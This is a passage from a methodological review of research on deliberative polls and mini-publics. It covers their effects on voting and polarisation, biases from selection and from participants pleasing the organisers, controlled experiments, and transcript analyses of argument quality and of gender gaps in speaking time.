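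Their most surprising claim concerns voting. In October 2020, a year after the event, the two groups intended to vote very differently, according to the figures in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*:

| | Participants | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 59.5% | 44.6% |
| Donald Trump | 31.3% | 40.8% |
| Biden's lead | 28.2 points | 3.8 points |

The researchers say this suggests "a dramatic effect of the treatment". But before the event, the controls' policy scores were already 0.33 points more conservative than the participants', a larger gap than the 0.27 points by which participants moved over the weekend. Controls were also 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school. The researchers show that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so selective dropout did not cause the voting gap. The groups were still not comparable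 to begin with. The comparison also leaves out vote intentions from before the weekend, which a difference-in-differences estimate would require.

A better test in the same article adjusts for many of these differences. The researchers built a model that predicted the controls' votes from their characteristics before the event, including their policy scores, party and opinions of both candidates, and then applied it to the participants. Its predictions were close to correct for most of them, but participants with initial policy scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to support Biden than the model predicted. Any effect on vote choice therefore seems to have been concentrated among people near the centre or somewhat to the left of it.

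Fishkin and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came through changes in policy views. They used mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of the event on policy views by the effect of policy views on voting. They found that changes in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or about 6 points for people who started with scores between 3 and 5. The estimate is valid only if no unmeasured trait affects both the change in policy views and the vote. For example, a voter who was already drifting away from the Republicans in 2019 might have moved left in Dallas and voted for Biden anyway.

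The evidence on turnout is mixed. About 91% of participants named one of the two main candidates, compared with about 85% of controls. Among people who started with scores between 3 and 5, where the researchers expected the largest effect, participants were 6.4 percentage points more likely to intend to vote, but this difference is not statistically significant (standard error 4.5 points). The mediation results stayed about the same when the researchers used public records of who had voted, which do not show vote choice, so the results do not depend on people exaggerating their turnout.

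The pandemic began between the event and the election and could have affected the two groups differently. But participants and controls with similar initial policy scores rated the federal government's response similarly.

### Later polls and Fishkin's present position

America in One Room has since held other polls, including the one in Pennsylvania. Traub's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* describes an online round in June 2023 on reforming American democracy. Republicans went from opposing to supporting the return of voting rights to people who had served their sentences for serious crimes. The share of Republicans satisfied with American democracy rose from 19% to 50%. The parties remained divided on ranked-choice voting, though Republicans moved closer to Democrats. In one group that Traub observed, several members stayed silent, and it wasn't clear how many had read the briefing. Traub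 suspected that few participants had held deep convictions about such technical reforms, which may have made their opinions easier to change.

Changes of this kind are typical of deliberative polls. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's analysis of nine national polls, in which 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly.

Fishkin has become more ambitious about what deliberation can do. *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, Fishkin and Moscrop's interview about his 2025 book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, presents deliberation as a way to reduce polarisation, misinformation and political cynicism. The 2019 results support the claim about polarisation among people who have just deliberated, but the follow-up gives little reason to expect a single weekend to reduce it for long.

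### Who turns up and who finishes

Randomly assigning people to be invited or to join the control group should prevent differences like those between the two groups in 2019. Meta's 2023 forum assigned people this way, but controls were about twice as likely to finish as invited people were to attend. The people who remain in such a poll are no longer two random halves of the same group.

Suppose organisers randomly divide 800 people, half of whom follow the news closely. While the poll is under way, news about the deficit lowers support for free tuition by 8 points among those who follow the news and has no effect on anyone else. The event itself changes nobody's mind.

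| | Invited people who attend | Controls who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the news | 120 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Do not follow the news | 40 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Share who follow the news | 75% | 53% |
| Average change in support | −6.0 points | −4.3 points |

The difference in differences is −1.7 points, although the event had no effect. Researchers can correct this by giving the second questionnaire to everyone who was invited, including those who didn't come. Half of all invited people and half of all controls follow the news, so both groups would fall by 4 points and the difference in differences would correctly be zero.

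Comparing everyone invited with everyone in the control group understates any effect of the event, because most invited people did not attend. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference between the groups by the attendance rate. With 40% attendance, a difference of 4 points implies an effect of 10 points on those who came, as long as the invitation did not affect the people who stayed away. This works only if nearly everyone answers the second questionnaire, and people who skipped the event may not want to.

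The bias in the example is small, and only very unusual recruitment would produce a 39-point rise in Republican support for a trade agreement. Such bias matters more for modest changes, and for engagement and voting a year later, because people willing to spend a weekend on politics may already be growing more engaged.

Luskin and colleagues offer some direct evidence that self-selection is not the main explanation. For the National Issues Convention, a 1996 American deliberative poll, organisers re-interviewed a random half of the people who had not attended and interviewed a fresh sample. Most of the significant changes remained when the researchers compared participants with either group.

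The British poll had no such comparison, but Luskin and colleagues argue that nothing in the news could plausibly have caused the changes. They add that outside events would not explain why the best-informed participants changed most. This second argument is weak, because well-informed people are also more likely to notice the news. Better evidence comes from eight later polls on electricity in and around Texas, which had broadly the same results with different participants and only partly overlapping panels of experts. A few persuasive speakers are unlikely to explain this consistency, although any slant shared by the briefings would have produced it too.

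### Pleasing the organisers

A control group also can't correct for participants who give the answers they think the organisers want. In Manchester, participants received £50, a free weekend in a good hotel and a chance to appear on television. People who enjoyed such an event may want it to look like a success, and they may guess that saying they changed their minds or speaking well of the other party would help.

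The organisers' main safeguard is to keep the final questionnaire confidential. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants also moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so anyone answering to please would have had to guess a different answer for each issue.

These replies are fairly convincing for the policy questions but less so for the thermometer, because after a weekend of civil discussion participants can easily tell which answer is the nice one. Confidentiality protects them from their group's judgement, but the organisers still read the answers. The later fall in reported warmth doesn't show whether the warmth was real, since both real warmth and politeness could wear off over ten months.

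### Reading or talking

The controls in Dallas received no briefing, met no experts and joined no discussion, so comparing them with the participants measures only the combined effect of all three. Participants might have changed their minds just as much if they had only read the briefing booklet at home.

Luskin and colleagues accept this, but argue that a deliberative poll succeeds if people end up with more informed and considered opinions, whichever part of the poll produced them. Fishkin and colleagues add that information alone produced little or no change in experiments that separated it from discussion.

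Knowing the combined effect of the briefing and the event is enough for an official who wants to know what people would think after a weekend like the one in Dallas. But a government that can't bring every voter to a hotel, and is considering mailing the briefing to every household instead, needs to know how much the briefing changes opinions by itself.

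## Controlled experiments on discussion, information and group composition

To find out whether people change their minds by reading or by talking, researchers have to randomly assign them to different parts of the deliberative process. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) did this in the New Haven deliberative poll of March 2002, as reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*.

### Reading and discussion in New Haven

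The poll covered two local issues: how much passenger service the regional airport should offer, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The organisers sent participants a briefing on both. On Saturday morning, 8 of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other 8 did the same for tax sharing. All 132 participants then filled in the questionnaire, switched topics for the afternoon, returned to both topics on Sunday, and filled in the questionnaire again.

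The mid-Saturday survey is the most informative because the two halves differed systematically only in what they had discussed that morning. By then, everyone had received the same briefing and had the same chance to talk to friends and family. The attitude scores below run from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate a preference for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over full local control. S is again the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line.

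| Views and knowledge of tax sharing | Before | After Saturday morning | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, tax-sharing groups | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Attitude, airport groups | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Correct answers, tax-sharing groups | 24% | 64% | 67% |
| Correct answers, airport groups | 27% | 34% | 52% |
| S, tax-sharing groups | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| S, airport groups | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

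People who spent the morning on tax sharing moved 0.31 points towards it, while those who spent the morning on the airport did not move. Once the airport groups turned to tax sharing, they moved 0.32 points and finished in almost the same place as the others. Knowledge and S followed the same pattern, although only two questions measured knowledge of each topic.

This suggests that posting a booklet to every household, though it might save a government money, would do little to inform people or change their opinions. The airport groups had the booklet and a good reason to read it, yet by Saturday lunchtime they knew only slightly more about tax sharing than before and had the same opinions. Some may have skipped those pages because they expected to cover the topic at the event, but people with no event to attend would have even less reason to read them.

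The morning session combined small-group talk with a panel of experts, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between what people learned from each other and what they learned from the panel. The effect also depended on the question. When Farrar and colleagues asked whether sharing should be voluntary or compulsory, the two halves had changed their views by similar amounts at midday.

The discussions made little difference to opinions on the airport. Participants preferred expanding the service to closing it. This preference weakened by 0.17 points among those who had discussed the airport and by 0.08 among those who had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Neither half changed much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues think most of the shift came from reading and conversation at home before the weekend. They may be right, but they had no control group of people who stayed away, so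 news coverage or the first questionnaire could also have caused it.

They attribute the contrast to salience. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. This explanation would fit the pattern List and colleagues found across nine deliberative polls, but an experiment with two topics can't establish that salience caused the contrast, since an airport and a tax differ in many other ways.

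### Group polarisation

Discussion can change opinions without improving them. By the 1970s, social psychologists had found that groups often reach more extreme decisions than their members preferred individually. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this finding to warn about deliberation. He called the tendency "a striking empirical regularity" in which people who already lean one way move further in that direction after talking to each other.

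One proposed mechanism is an unbalanced supply of arguments. Suppose four people oppose free tuition. Each knows two arguments against it that the others have not heard, and all four know the same single argument in favour. After they share everything they know, each knows eight arguments against free tuition and still only one in favour. All four now have more reason to oppose it than before, without any of them having reasoned badly.

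Another mechanism is social comparison. People want the group's approval, so they move towards the view that seems to prevail, or slightly beyond it to look like especially good members. Those who think their opinion is unpopular may keep quiet, which removes arguments from the discussion and worsens the imbalance. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* adds that people have little reason to examine a claim critically when everyone seems to agree with it.

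The mechanisms have different remedies. If the four opponents of free tuition had read a briefing with seven more arguments for free tuition, they would have ended with eight arguments on each side. But a briefing doesn't help someone who has good arguments and is afraid to use them. That person needs a moderator who invites quiet members to speak, or a private questionnaire at the end.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested like-minded groups with 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative.

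The title refers to Ackerman and Fishkin's proposed Deliberation Day. The experiment points to a practical problem with the proposal, because people would meet near where they live and neighbours often vote alike. A lottery among Boulder residents would still produce mostly liberal groups, and any mini-public drawn only from a politically lopsided town would be similarly skewed. Schkade and colleagues studied only like-minded groups, so their results don't show how the same people would have responded to opponents.

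### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä made that comparison directly in an experiment on immigration, reported in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013) and published in final form in 2015. They sent 14 questions to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in and around the Finnish city of Turku and combined each respondent's answers into a score from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most in favour). They excluded people near the middle and invited the rest to volunteer for a day of discussion.

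86 opponents and 121 supporters of immigration took part. The researchers randomly assigned them either to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. Another 369 volunteers stayed at home and only answered surveys. Every group received a short factual briefing and had a trained moderator, who read out rules about justifying one's own opinions and respecting those of others. The discussion lasted about three hours, with a break for lunch.

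| | Before | After | Three weeks later | Change on the day | Change minus controls' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 | +1.80 | +1.31 |
| Opponents, controls | 4.21 | 4.70 | | +0.49 | |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
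| Supporters, controls | 10.06 | 9.55 | | −0.51 | |

Grönlund and colleagues found that opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became less hostile to it, whereas Sunstein's law predicts that they would become more hostile. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more supportive, as the law predicts, but the researchers conclude that the results as a whole show no systematic polarisation.

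The control group, who stayed at home, makes this conclusion less secure. Opponents in the control group also became friendlier to immigration, so those in like-minded groups moved only 0.18 points more than they probably would have anyway. Supporters in the control group became less favourable, so compared with them, supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.80 points further in the direction they already leaned. The average distance between opponents and supporters shrank by 1.84 points in the mixed groups, 1.00 in the control group and 0.39 in the like-minded groups. Compared with staying at home, mixed discussion seems to have brought the two sides closer together, while like-minded discussion kept them further apart.

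The controls' movement towards the middle may be regression to the mean or, as Grönlund and colleagues suggest, panel conditioning. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change should remove both, but the results are imprecise. The like-minded groups included only 42 opponents, who happened to start closer to the middle than the opponents in mixed groups. The most hostile invited opponents also tended not to turn up, whereas controls only had to return a questionnaire.

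Relative to the controls, all four kinds of participant became more favourable to immigration. Group polarisation can't explain a shift in the same direction among people who started on opposite sides. Participants may have found the arguments for immigration more convincing, or given the answers that seemed more respectable at a university event. Grönlund and colleagues point out that like-minded opponents moved a further 0.42 points in the three weeks after going home, when any pressure from the group or the moderator should have faded. By then, 24 of the 86 opponents in their published analysis had crossed to the supporters' side of the scale.

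Meeting an immigrant may also have mattered. Some groups happened to include one, and the 28 opponents in those groups shifted 0.80 points more than other opponents, after the researchers adjusted for several other factors. It is hard to know whether they responded to new arguments or to the person making them.

Learning does not explain the changes in opinion. Correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, by about the same amount in every kind of group, and the gains came on questions that the briefing had answered. But people who learned more did not change their opinions more. In New Haven and in the first British poll, knowledge and opinion had changed together, which suggested that people changed their minds because of what they learned. In Turku, everyone received the same information, but opponents of immigration still changed their opinions much more when they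 sat with people who disagreed with them.

The experiment doesn't show whether moderators and rules held polarisation back, because every group had both. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues examined that question in discussions about the Swedish language and found that moderated discussion rules counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. It seems difficult to predict who will become more extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found that people who became more extreme in a Finnish experiment on immigration had similar social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles to people who became more moderate.

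### Persuasion at randomly assigned tables

Real mini-publics rarely consist entirely of like-minded people, but chance often puts a few more conservatives at one table and a few more liberals at another. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) used this variation to measure how much participants influence each other. On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks gathered nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities to discuss how to reduce the federal deficit. Staff handed out shuffled cards with table numbers at the door. The analysis covers 2,793 people at 339 tables, which typically seated ten.

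Participants rated six proposals before and after the day, including higher taxes on the rich, cuts to defence and a federal sales tax. Esterling and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of several parts:

answer = constant + θ + ζ + ε

Here θ is the person's general position from left to right, ζ is the part of their view on the particular proposal that θ doesn't explain, and ε is random error. Only changes in θ or ζ that come from the people at the table count as persuasion. Without separating ε from θ and ζ, the unstable answers that worried Converse could be mistaken for changes of mind.

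A shuffled deck decided who sat where, so people's tablemates were unrelated to their own opinions. If people at conservative tables end up further right than similar people at liberal tables, their tablemates must have caused the difference. Esterling and colleagues found a large effect of this kind, about the same size for liberals, moderates and conservatives. They expected Sunstein's law to show up as an extra pull on conservatives at conservative tables and on liberals at liberal ones, but found none.

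This result is narrower than their article's title suggests. If the pull is equal for everyone, a conservative who sits with conservatives still ends up further right than they would at a mixed table, and Sunstein could reasonably call that polarisation. The results rule out a strong version of the law, in which the pull is stronger among people who already agree. They don't show that like-minded tables are harmless, and the event had few such tables.

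People at the same table also tended to change their views on particular proposals in the same direction, more than their ideology would predict. If everyone else at the table became more supportive of a sales tax, the remaining person probably did too. Esterling and colleagues take this as evidence that people responded to reasons as well as to ideological appeals. Each table had its own moderator, and one who revealed a preference could have produced the same pattern, although the organisers had trained moderators not to take part in the substance of the discussion.

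Liberals who found the discussion informative tended to move towards spending cuts, and conservatives who found it informative tended to move towards taxing the rich. People may have changed their minds because they learned something, or called the discussion informative because they had changed their minds.

The findings depend partly on the statistical model. When Esterling and colleagues used an older method that compares raw answers before and after discussion, table composition had a significant effect on only two of the six proposals, and on none once they corrected for having run six tests. They argue that random error in the answers hides the effect, which is plausible. They also repeated their main analysis on a 2007 health care event in California and obtained the same results. AmericaSpeaks ran that event too, with a similar design, so the replication provides little evidence about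 discussions without AmericaSpeaks' moderators and reading materials.

### Why eighty studies disagree

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 published studies of discussion and polarisation. Of these, 29 found more polarisation after discussion, 31 found less, and the rest found no effect or no clear direction.

One reason for the split is that researchers use "deliberation" for very different activities. In 15 of the studies the discussion lasted less than an hour, while in 17 it lasted more than three days. In a few studies, participants only watched other people deliberate or saw videos online.

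Researchers also define polarisation differently. Some mean that a group's average opinion becomes more extreme, and others mean that opposing camps move further apart. An event can produce either or both. In the Finnish like-minded groups, supporters became slightly more extreme, but the distance between supporters and opponents fell a little. Other researchers measure hostility instead of opinions. Discussion reduced hostility in 54% of the studies of feelings, but it reduced polarisation in only 34% of the studies of opinions.

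The design of the discussion accounts for some of the largest differences:

| Design | Studies | More polarisation | Less polarisation | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% | 19% |
| With a moderator | 46 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Without a moderator | 25 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

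These figures fit the proposed mechanisms. Mixed groups supply arguments that like-minded groups lack, and a moderator can make them easier to voice. The review has much less evidence on briefings, because only seven of the studies clearly gave participants no information.

The table can't show how much each feature contributes, because studies that use one tend to use the others. Political scientists usually want to test deliberation as democratic theorists describe it, so they recruit a varied group, hire moderators and write a briefing. Social psychologists more often give a small group a short task. About 59% of the political science studies found less polarisation, compared with 16% of those in social psychology. If political scientists always used a feature that had no effect, the table would still link it to less polarisation.

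Researchers' expectations may add to the difference. Political scientists tend to expect discussion to calm disagreement, while psychologists tend to expect it to push groups to extremes. Journals in each field may be more likely to publish results that match that field's expectations. Caluwaerts and colleagues also suggest that moderators may convey what the organisers hope to find.

One drawback of counting studies, as Caluwaerts and colleagues do in their review, is that an experiment with 63 people counts as much as one with nearly 3,000. Still, their review makes it hard to defend the claim that discussion generally polarises people or that it generally brings them together. In the studies they counted, the most promising conditions for reducing polarisation were a mixed group and a moderator, which most well-run mini-publics have.

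### Control and realism

To test whether moderators matter, researchers have to leave some groups without one. Farrar and colleagues point out that if some participants in a real consultation get a poorer discussion, the organisers can use only the remaining participants' answers as evidence of what the public would think under good conditions. In New Haven, everyone eventually discussed both topics, so the organisers kept the whole sample. But the cleanest comparison lasted only one morning, because by Sunday both halves of the sample had discussed the same topics, though in a different order.

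The Finnish researchers had more control, but they created groups that rarely exist outside an experiment. Their like-minded groups consisted of strangers who met for a few hours and never learned the researchers had sorted them by opinion. Members of a party branch or an online community know they are among allies and will see each other again, which gives them more reason to conform. The experiment may therefore understate how much like-minded people influence each other's opinions in ordinary life.

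Experimental groups also seldom decide anything. The groups in Turku only gave their opinions, while members of a citizens' assembly may spend months on a proposal that their government has promised to answer. Higher stakes could make people listen more carefully or defend their side more stubbornly. Very few of the studies in the review by Caluwaerts and colleagues followed participants beyond the end of the discussion, so they can't show whether the effects last.

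Even a well-designed experiment usually randomises who sits together but not what they say. Esterling and colleagues could show that conservative tablemates moved people to the right, but not which arguments moved them. They avoided comparing tables by the arguments people made, because those arguments depend on how each discussion unfolds. For example, a table where someone makes a strong case for a sales tax may also have had members who were already open to one. To learn what persuaded people, researchers have to study the conversations themselves, without the benefit of random assignment.

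## Transcripts and records of what happens inside the groups

If support for free tuition falls from 59% to 47%, the participants may have heard good reasons to oppose it, or they may have gone along with the most confident people at their tables. The averages would look the same either way. The difference matters to deliberative theorists such as Cohen, who wanted reasons, not power, to settle a discussion. Researchers have tried to find out which happened by tracking each person's answers from one survey to the next and by reading transcripts of the discussions.

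### Changes that averages hide

Suppose four people rate free tuition from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, which could end in either of two ways:

| | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Beth | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Carl | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Dan | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The final ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in both outcomes, so a pollster who saw only the totals could not tell them apart. In outcome A everyone moved one point towards the middle, while in outcome B Beth became a supporter and Carl an opponent. Goyal and colleagues argue that a pattern like A suggests conformity or regression to the mean, while reshuffling like that in B, which they call opinion mixing, suggests that people reconsidered the question.

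To measure it they use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). For every pair of people, one checks whether the person who gave the higher rating before the discussion still gives the higher rating afterwards. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four people form six pairs. In outcome A all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In outcome B Carl drops below both Ana and Beth, which reverses two pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A complete reversal would give −1. If everyone moved up by two points, τ would stay at 1, because the order would not change.

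Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two of Meta's online polls. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls across 32 countries. The 2023 poll was the forum on AI chatbots.

| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
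| Questions on which disagreement grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers, before | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" answers, after | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |

The deliberators had a lower τ than the controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2. At the median τ, this was 37.6% for deliberators and 35.2% for controls in 2022, and 33.7% and 30.8% in 2023, so deliberation added two or three pairs in every hundred. About a third of pairs changed order among the controls, who only filled in the questionnaire twice, presumably in large part because of the unstable answers that Converse described.

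Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign of "genuine reconsideration". It is evidence against the idea that everyone drifted in parallel. But they calculated τ across all participants, who had talked in hundreds of separate small groups. If each group had followed its most forceful member, the groups would have moved in different directions, and the order of people across the whole sample would have changed even though nobody had weighed an argument.

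Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the answers, which grows as people spread out along the scale. Answering twice made the controls' opinions slightly less spread out on almost every question. Among deliberators, disagreement grew on 39% of the questions in 2022 and shrank on the rest. In 2023 it grew on only 9%, and on 20 of the 44 questions the variance fell by more than a tenth. Caluwaerts and colleagues had traced some of the conflict between earlier studies to differences in design, but here the same people, under the same rules, converged on some questions and diverged on others.

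People who started far from the average also moved towards it slightly more than controls did. Any fall in the correlation between the two sets of answers tends to produce this movement, so it is not really separate evidence. The calculations exclude anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, including people who formed a view at the event.

### What people said and how opinions moved

Goyal and colleagues could match the transcripts neatly to the survey questions for a 2021 event called Shaping Our Future, but not for the 2022 and 2023 polls. The 2021 event involved 617 people and 38 American colleges and universities. In one session, 60 groups discussed three proposals for changing how the United States elects its president. In another, 56 groups discussed five proposals on climate and the economy, including a wealth tax and monthly cash grants of $1,000 for all adults. Together,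 the sessions gave 460 combinations of a group and a proposal.

The researchers had OpenAI's language models rate 6,232 statements from the 116 groups on three scales:

- Expressed support: whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2).
- Justification: how far the statement included examples or anecdotes to back up the speaker's point, from 1 to 5.
- Novelty: how far it introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions, from 1 to 5.

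They averaged the ratings for each group and proposal, then used a regression to relate these averages to the change in the group's average opinion, controlling for its initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal. A one-point rise in expressed support was associated with a 1.60-point shift in opinion towards the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale. If statements about the wealth tax were neutral on average in one group and halfway between neutral and supportive in another, the second group would be expected to end up 0.8 points more favourable.

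Justification strengthened this link. Each point of support went with the 1.60-point shift in groups with average justification, and with a shift of about 2.07 points where justification was one point higher. Novelty made no significant difference. Goyal and colleagues suggest that moderators encourage people to back up their positions instead of pressing for new information.

That advice goes a little beyond the results. The estimate for novelty is so imprecise that its effect could be almost as large as that of justification, and the researchers warn that they may need a better measure of novelty. The finding on justification is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.021).

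A harder problem is that people who have already changed their minds will say so. Someone persuaded by the briefing to favour the wealth tax would speak for it and later report supporting it, without having influenced anybody. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the opinions of people who had said nothing about the proposal, on average 28% of each group. A one-point rise in support still went with a 1.19-point shift in these listeners' opinions, and justification again strengthened the link.

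This makes it more likely that the speakers influenced the listeners. It doesn't establish how, because a silent person who follows the crowd would also move towards whichever side spoke most. The evidence that reasons changed opinions comes mainly from the role of justification. But the quality of argument wasn't randomly assigned, so groups that gave more examples may have differed in other ways, such as having livelier or better-informed members. The event also had no control group, so some of the changes in opinion may have come from panel conditioning.

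The ratings are also open to question. Four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements as supportive, neutral or opposed, and all four agreed on only 15. The researchers then compared the language model with each student in turn, using the other three students' average as the standard, and the model did at least as well in 150 of 160 comparisons. So the model labels support about as well as a person does, but people often disagree on the labels. The check did not cover the ratings of justification or novelty.

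### The Discourse Quality Index

Before language models could do this work, researchers paid people to code transcripts by hand. Their best-known tool is the Discourse Quality Index, which Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues developed for parliamentary debates and based on Habermas's idea of good discussion. Coders score each speech on several components. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, used an updated version to study discussions about immigration:

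| Component | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Gives no reason | Examines the problem in depth, with several well-justified arguments |
| Common good | Mentions no wider interest | Appeals to the interests of the world community |
| Respect for arguments | Belittles another participant's argument | Says it has value |
| Respect for groups | Denigrates migrants | Shows them explicit respect |
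| Questions | Asks none | Asks one |
| Stories | Tells none | Describes a personal experience |

EuroPolis brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels in May 2009 to talk in 25 small groups with simultaneous translation. Gerber and colleagues coded 944 speeches from 13 of the groups. They counted a participant as meeting a standard if at least one of that participant's speeches met it, because they did not expect people to argue brilliantly every time they spoke.

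The average participant had about a 70% chance of telling a story, a 50% chance of showing explicit respect for someone else's argument, and a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification. One in ten participants met all six standards, and people who met the harder ones usually met the easier ones too. Gerber and colleagues present this as a refutation of the critic Shawn Rosenberg, who holds that most participants offer only short, unelaborated statements. They have a good case on respect and questioning, but Rosenberg was not far wrong about justification, since a typical participant probably never gave a sophisticated one.

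Gerber and colleagues also tested whether better arguments changed participants' views more. In groups whose speeches were better justified on average, members' views on immigration changed more, though not in any particular direction. An earlier analysis of EuroPolis, which relied on participants' own ratings of their discussions, had found no such effect. The new result is fragile because it rests on 13 groups. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists under the article's title a 2022 reanalysis by Loomas and colleagues, who obtained the same estimate from the same data, with a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

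The two transcript studies define justification differently. In the study of 116 groups, a statement scored highly if it contained examples or anecdotes. The version of the index used for EuroPolis counts a conclusion supported only by illustrations as poorly justified. A student who describes dropping out of college because of the fees would therefore score high in the first study and low in the second.

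### Who speaks and who gets heard

In the 1990s, the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected to narrow views of what counts as a good argument. As Scudder summarises their objection, a discussion that allows only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes those who express themselves through emotion or rhetoric. Sanders added that "some kinds of people routinely speak more than others", so participation isn't equal even if everyone has the same right to speak. Young wanted deliberation to make room for greetings, rhetoric and storytelling.

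A mini-public with perfect quotas may still give most of its influence to confident, educated members. A secret ballot counts every vote equally, but it can't correct for arguments that went unheard because the people who would have made them kept quiet.

The EuroPolis transcripts support part of the objection. Working-class participants scored lower on the quality of their contributions. The gap came from Southern and especially Central and Eastern Europe, where working-class participants did not give a single sophisticated justification. Participants with lower scores were also somewhat more likely to say they had held back thoughts for fear of others' reactions. But women scored about as well as men, and storytelling was not a distinct style of speaking among disadvantaged groups, since the people who gave the most sophisticated justifications also told stories.

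The scoring may exaggerate differences in ability, because someone who speaks ten times has ten chances to reach each standard. Measuring speaking time directly is therefore useful. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker did this in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose a principle for sharing out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously, and they recorded each person on a separate audio track. An equal share of speaking time would be 20% each.

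| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for 13% of the time, and women reached equal speaking time only when they outnumbered men by four to one. Under unanimity, women in the minority spoke almost as much as the men. Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to an expectation that everyone should have a say, which arises because a unanimous decision needs every vote. Men in the minority benefit from the same expectation, so a lone man among four women spoke for 29% of the time.

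This theory predicts that women should have done better under majority rule in groups with three women, where they could outvote the men, but the gap was as large as in groups with one woman. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result is noise, which is possible with only six to ten groups in each condition.

Members who spoke more also tended to have more influence. After the discussion, each person privately named the group's most influential member. Where women were in the minority, a woman was named most often in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Where women were in the majority, the figures were 73% and 53%. No lone woman was ever named most often under majority rule. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, link such differences to how people interrupt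 each other. In groups with few women and majority rule, women received more negative interruptions than positive ones when they spoke, and then lost influence in others' eyes and their own.

Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are few and majority rule when they are a large majority. Quotas usually prevent such imbalances across a whole mini-public, but not at every table. Unanimity also has drawbacks identified by Elster and others, including pressure on dissenters to give way.

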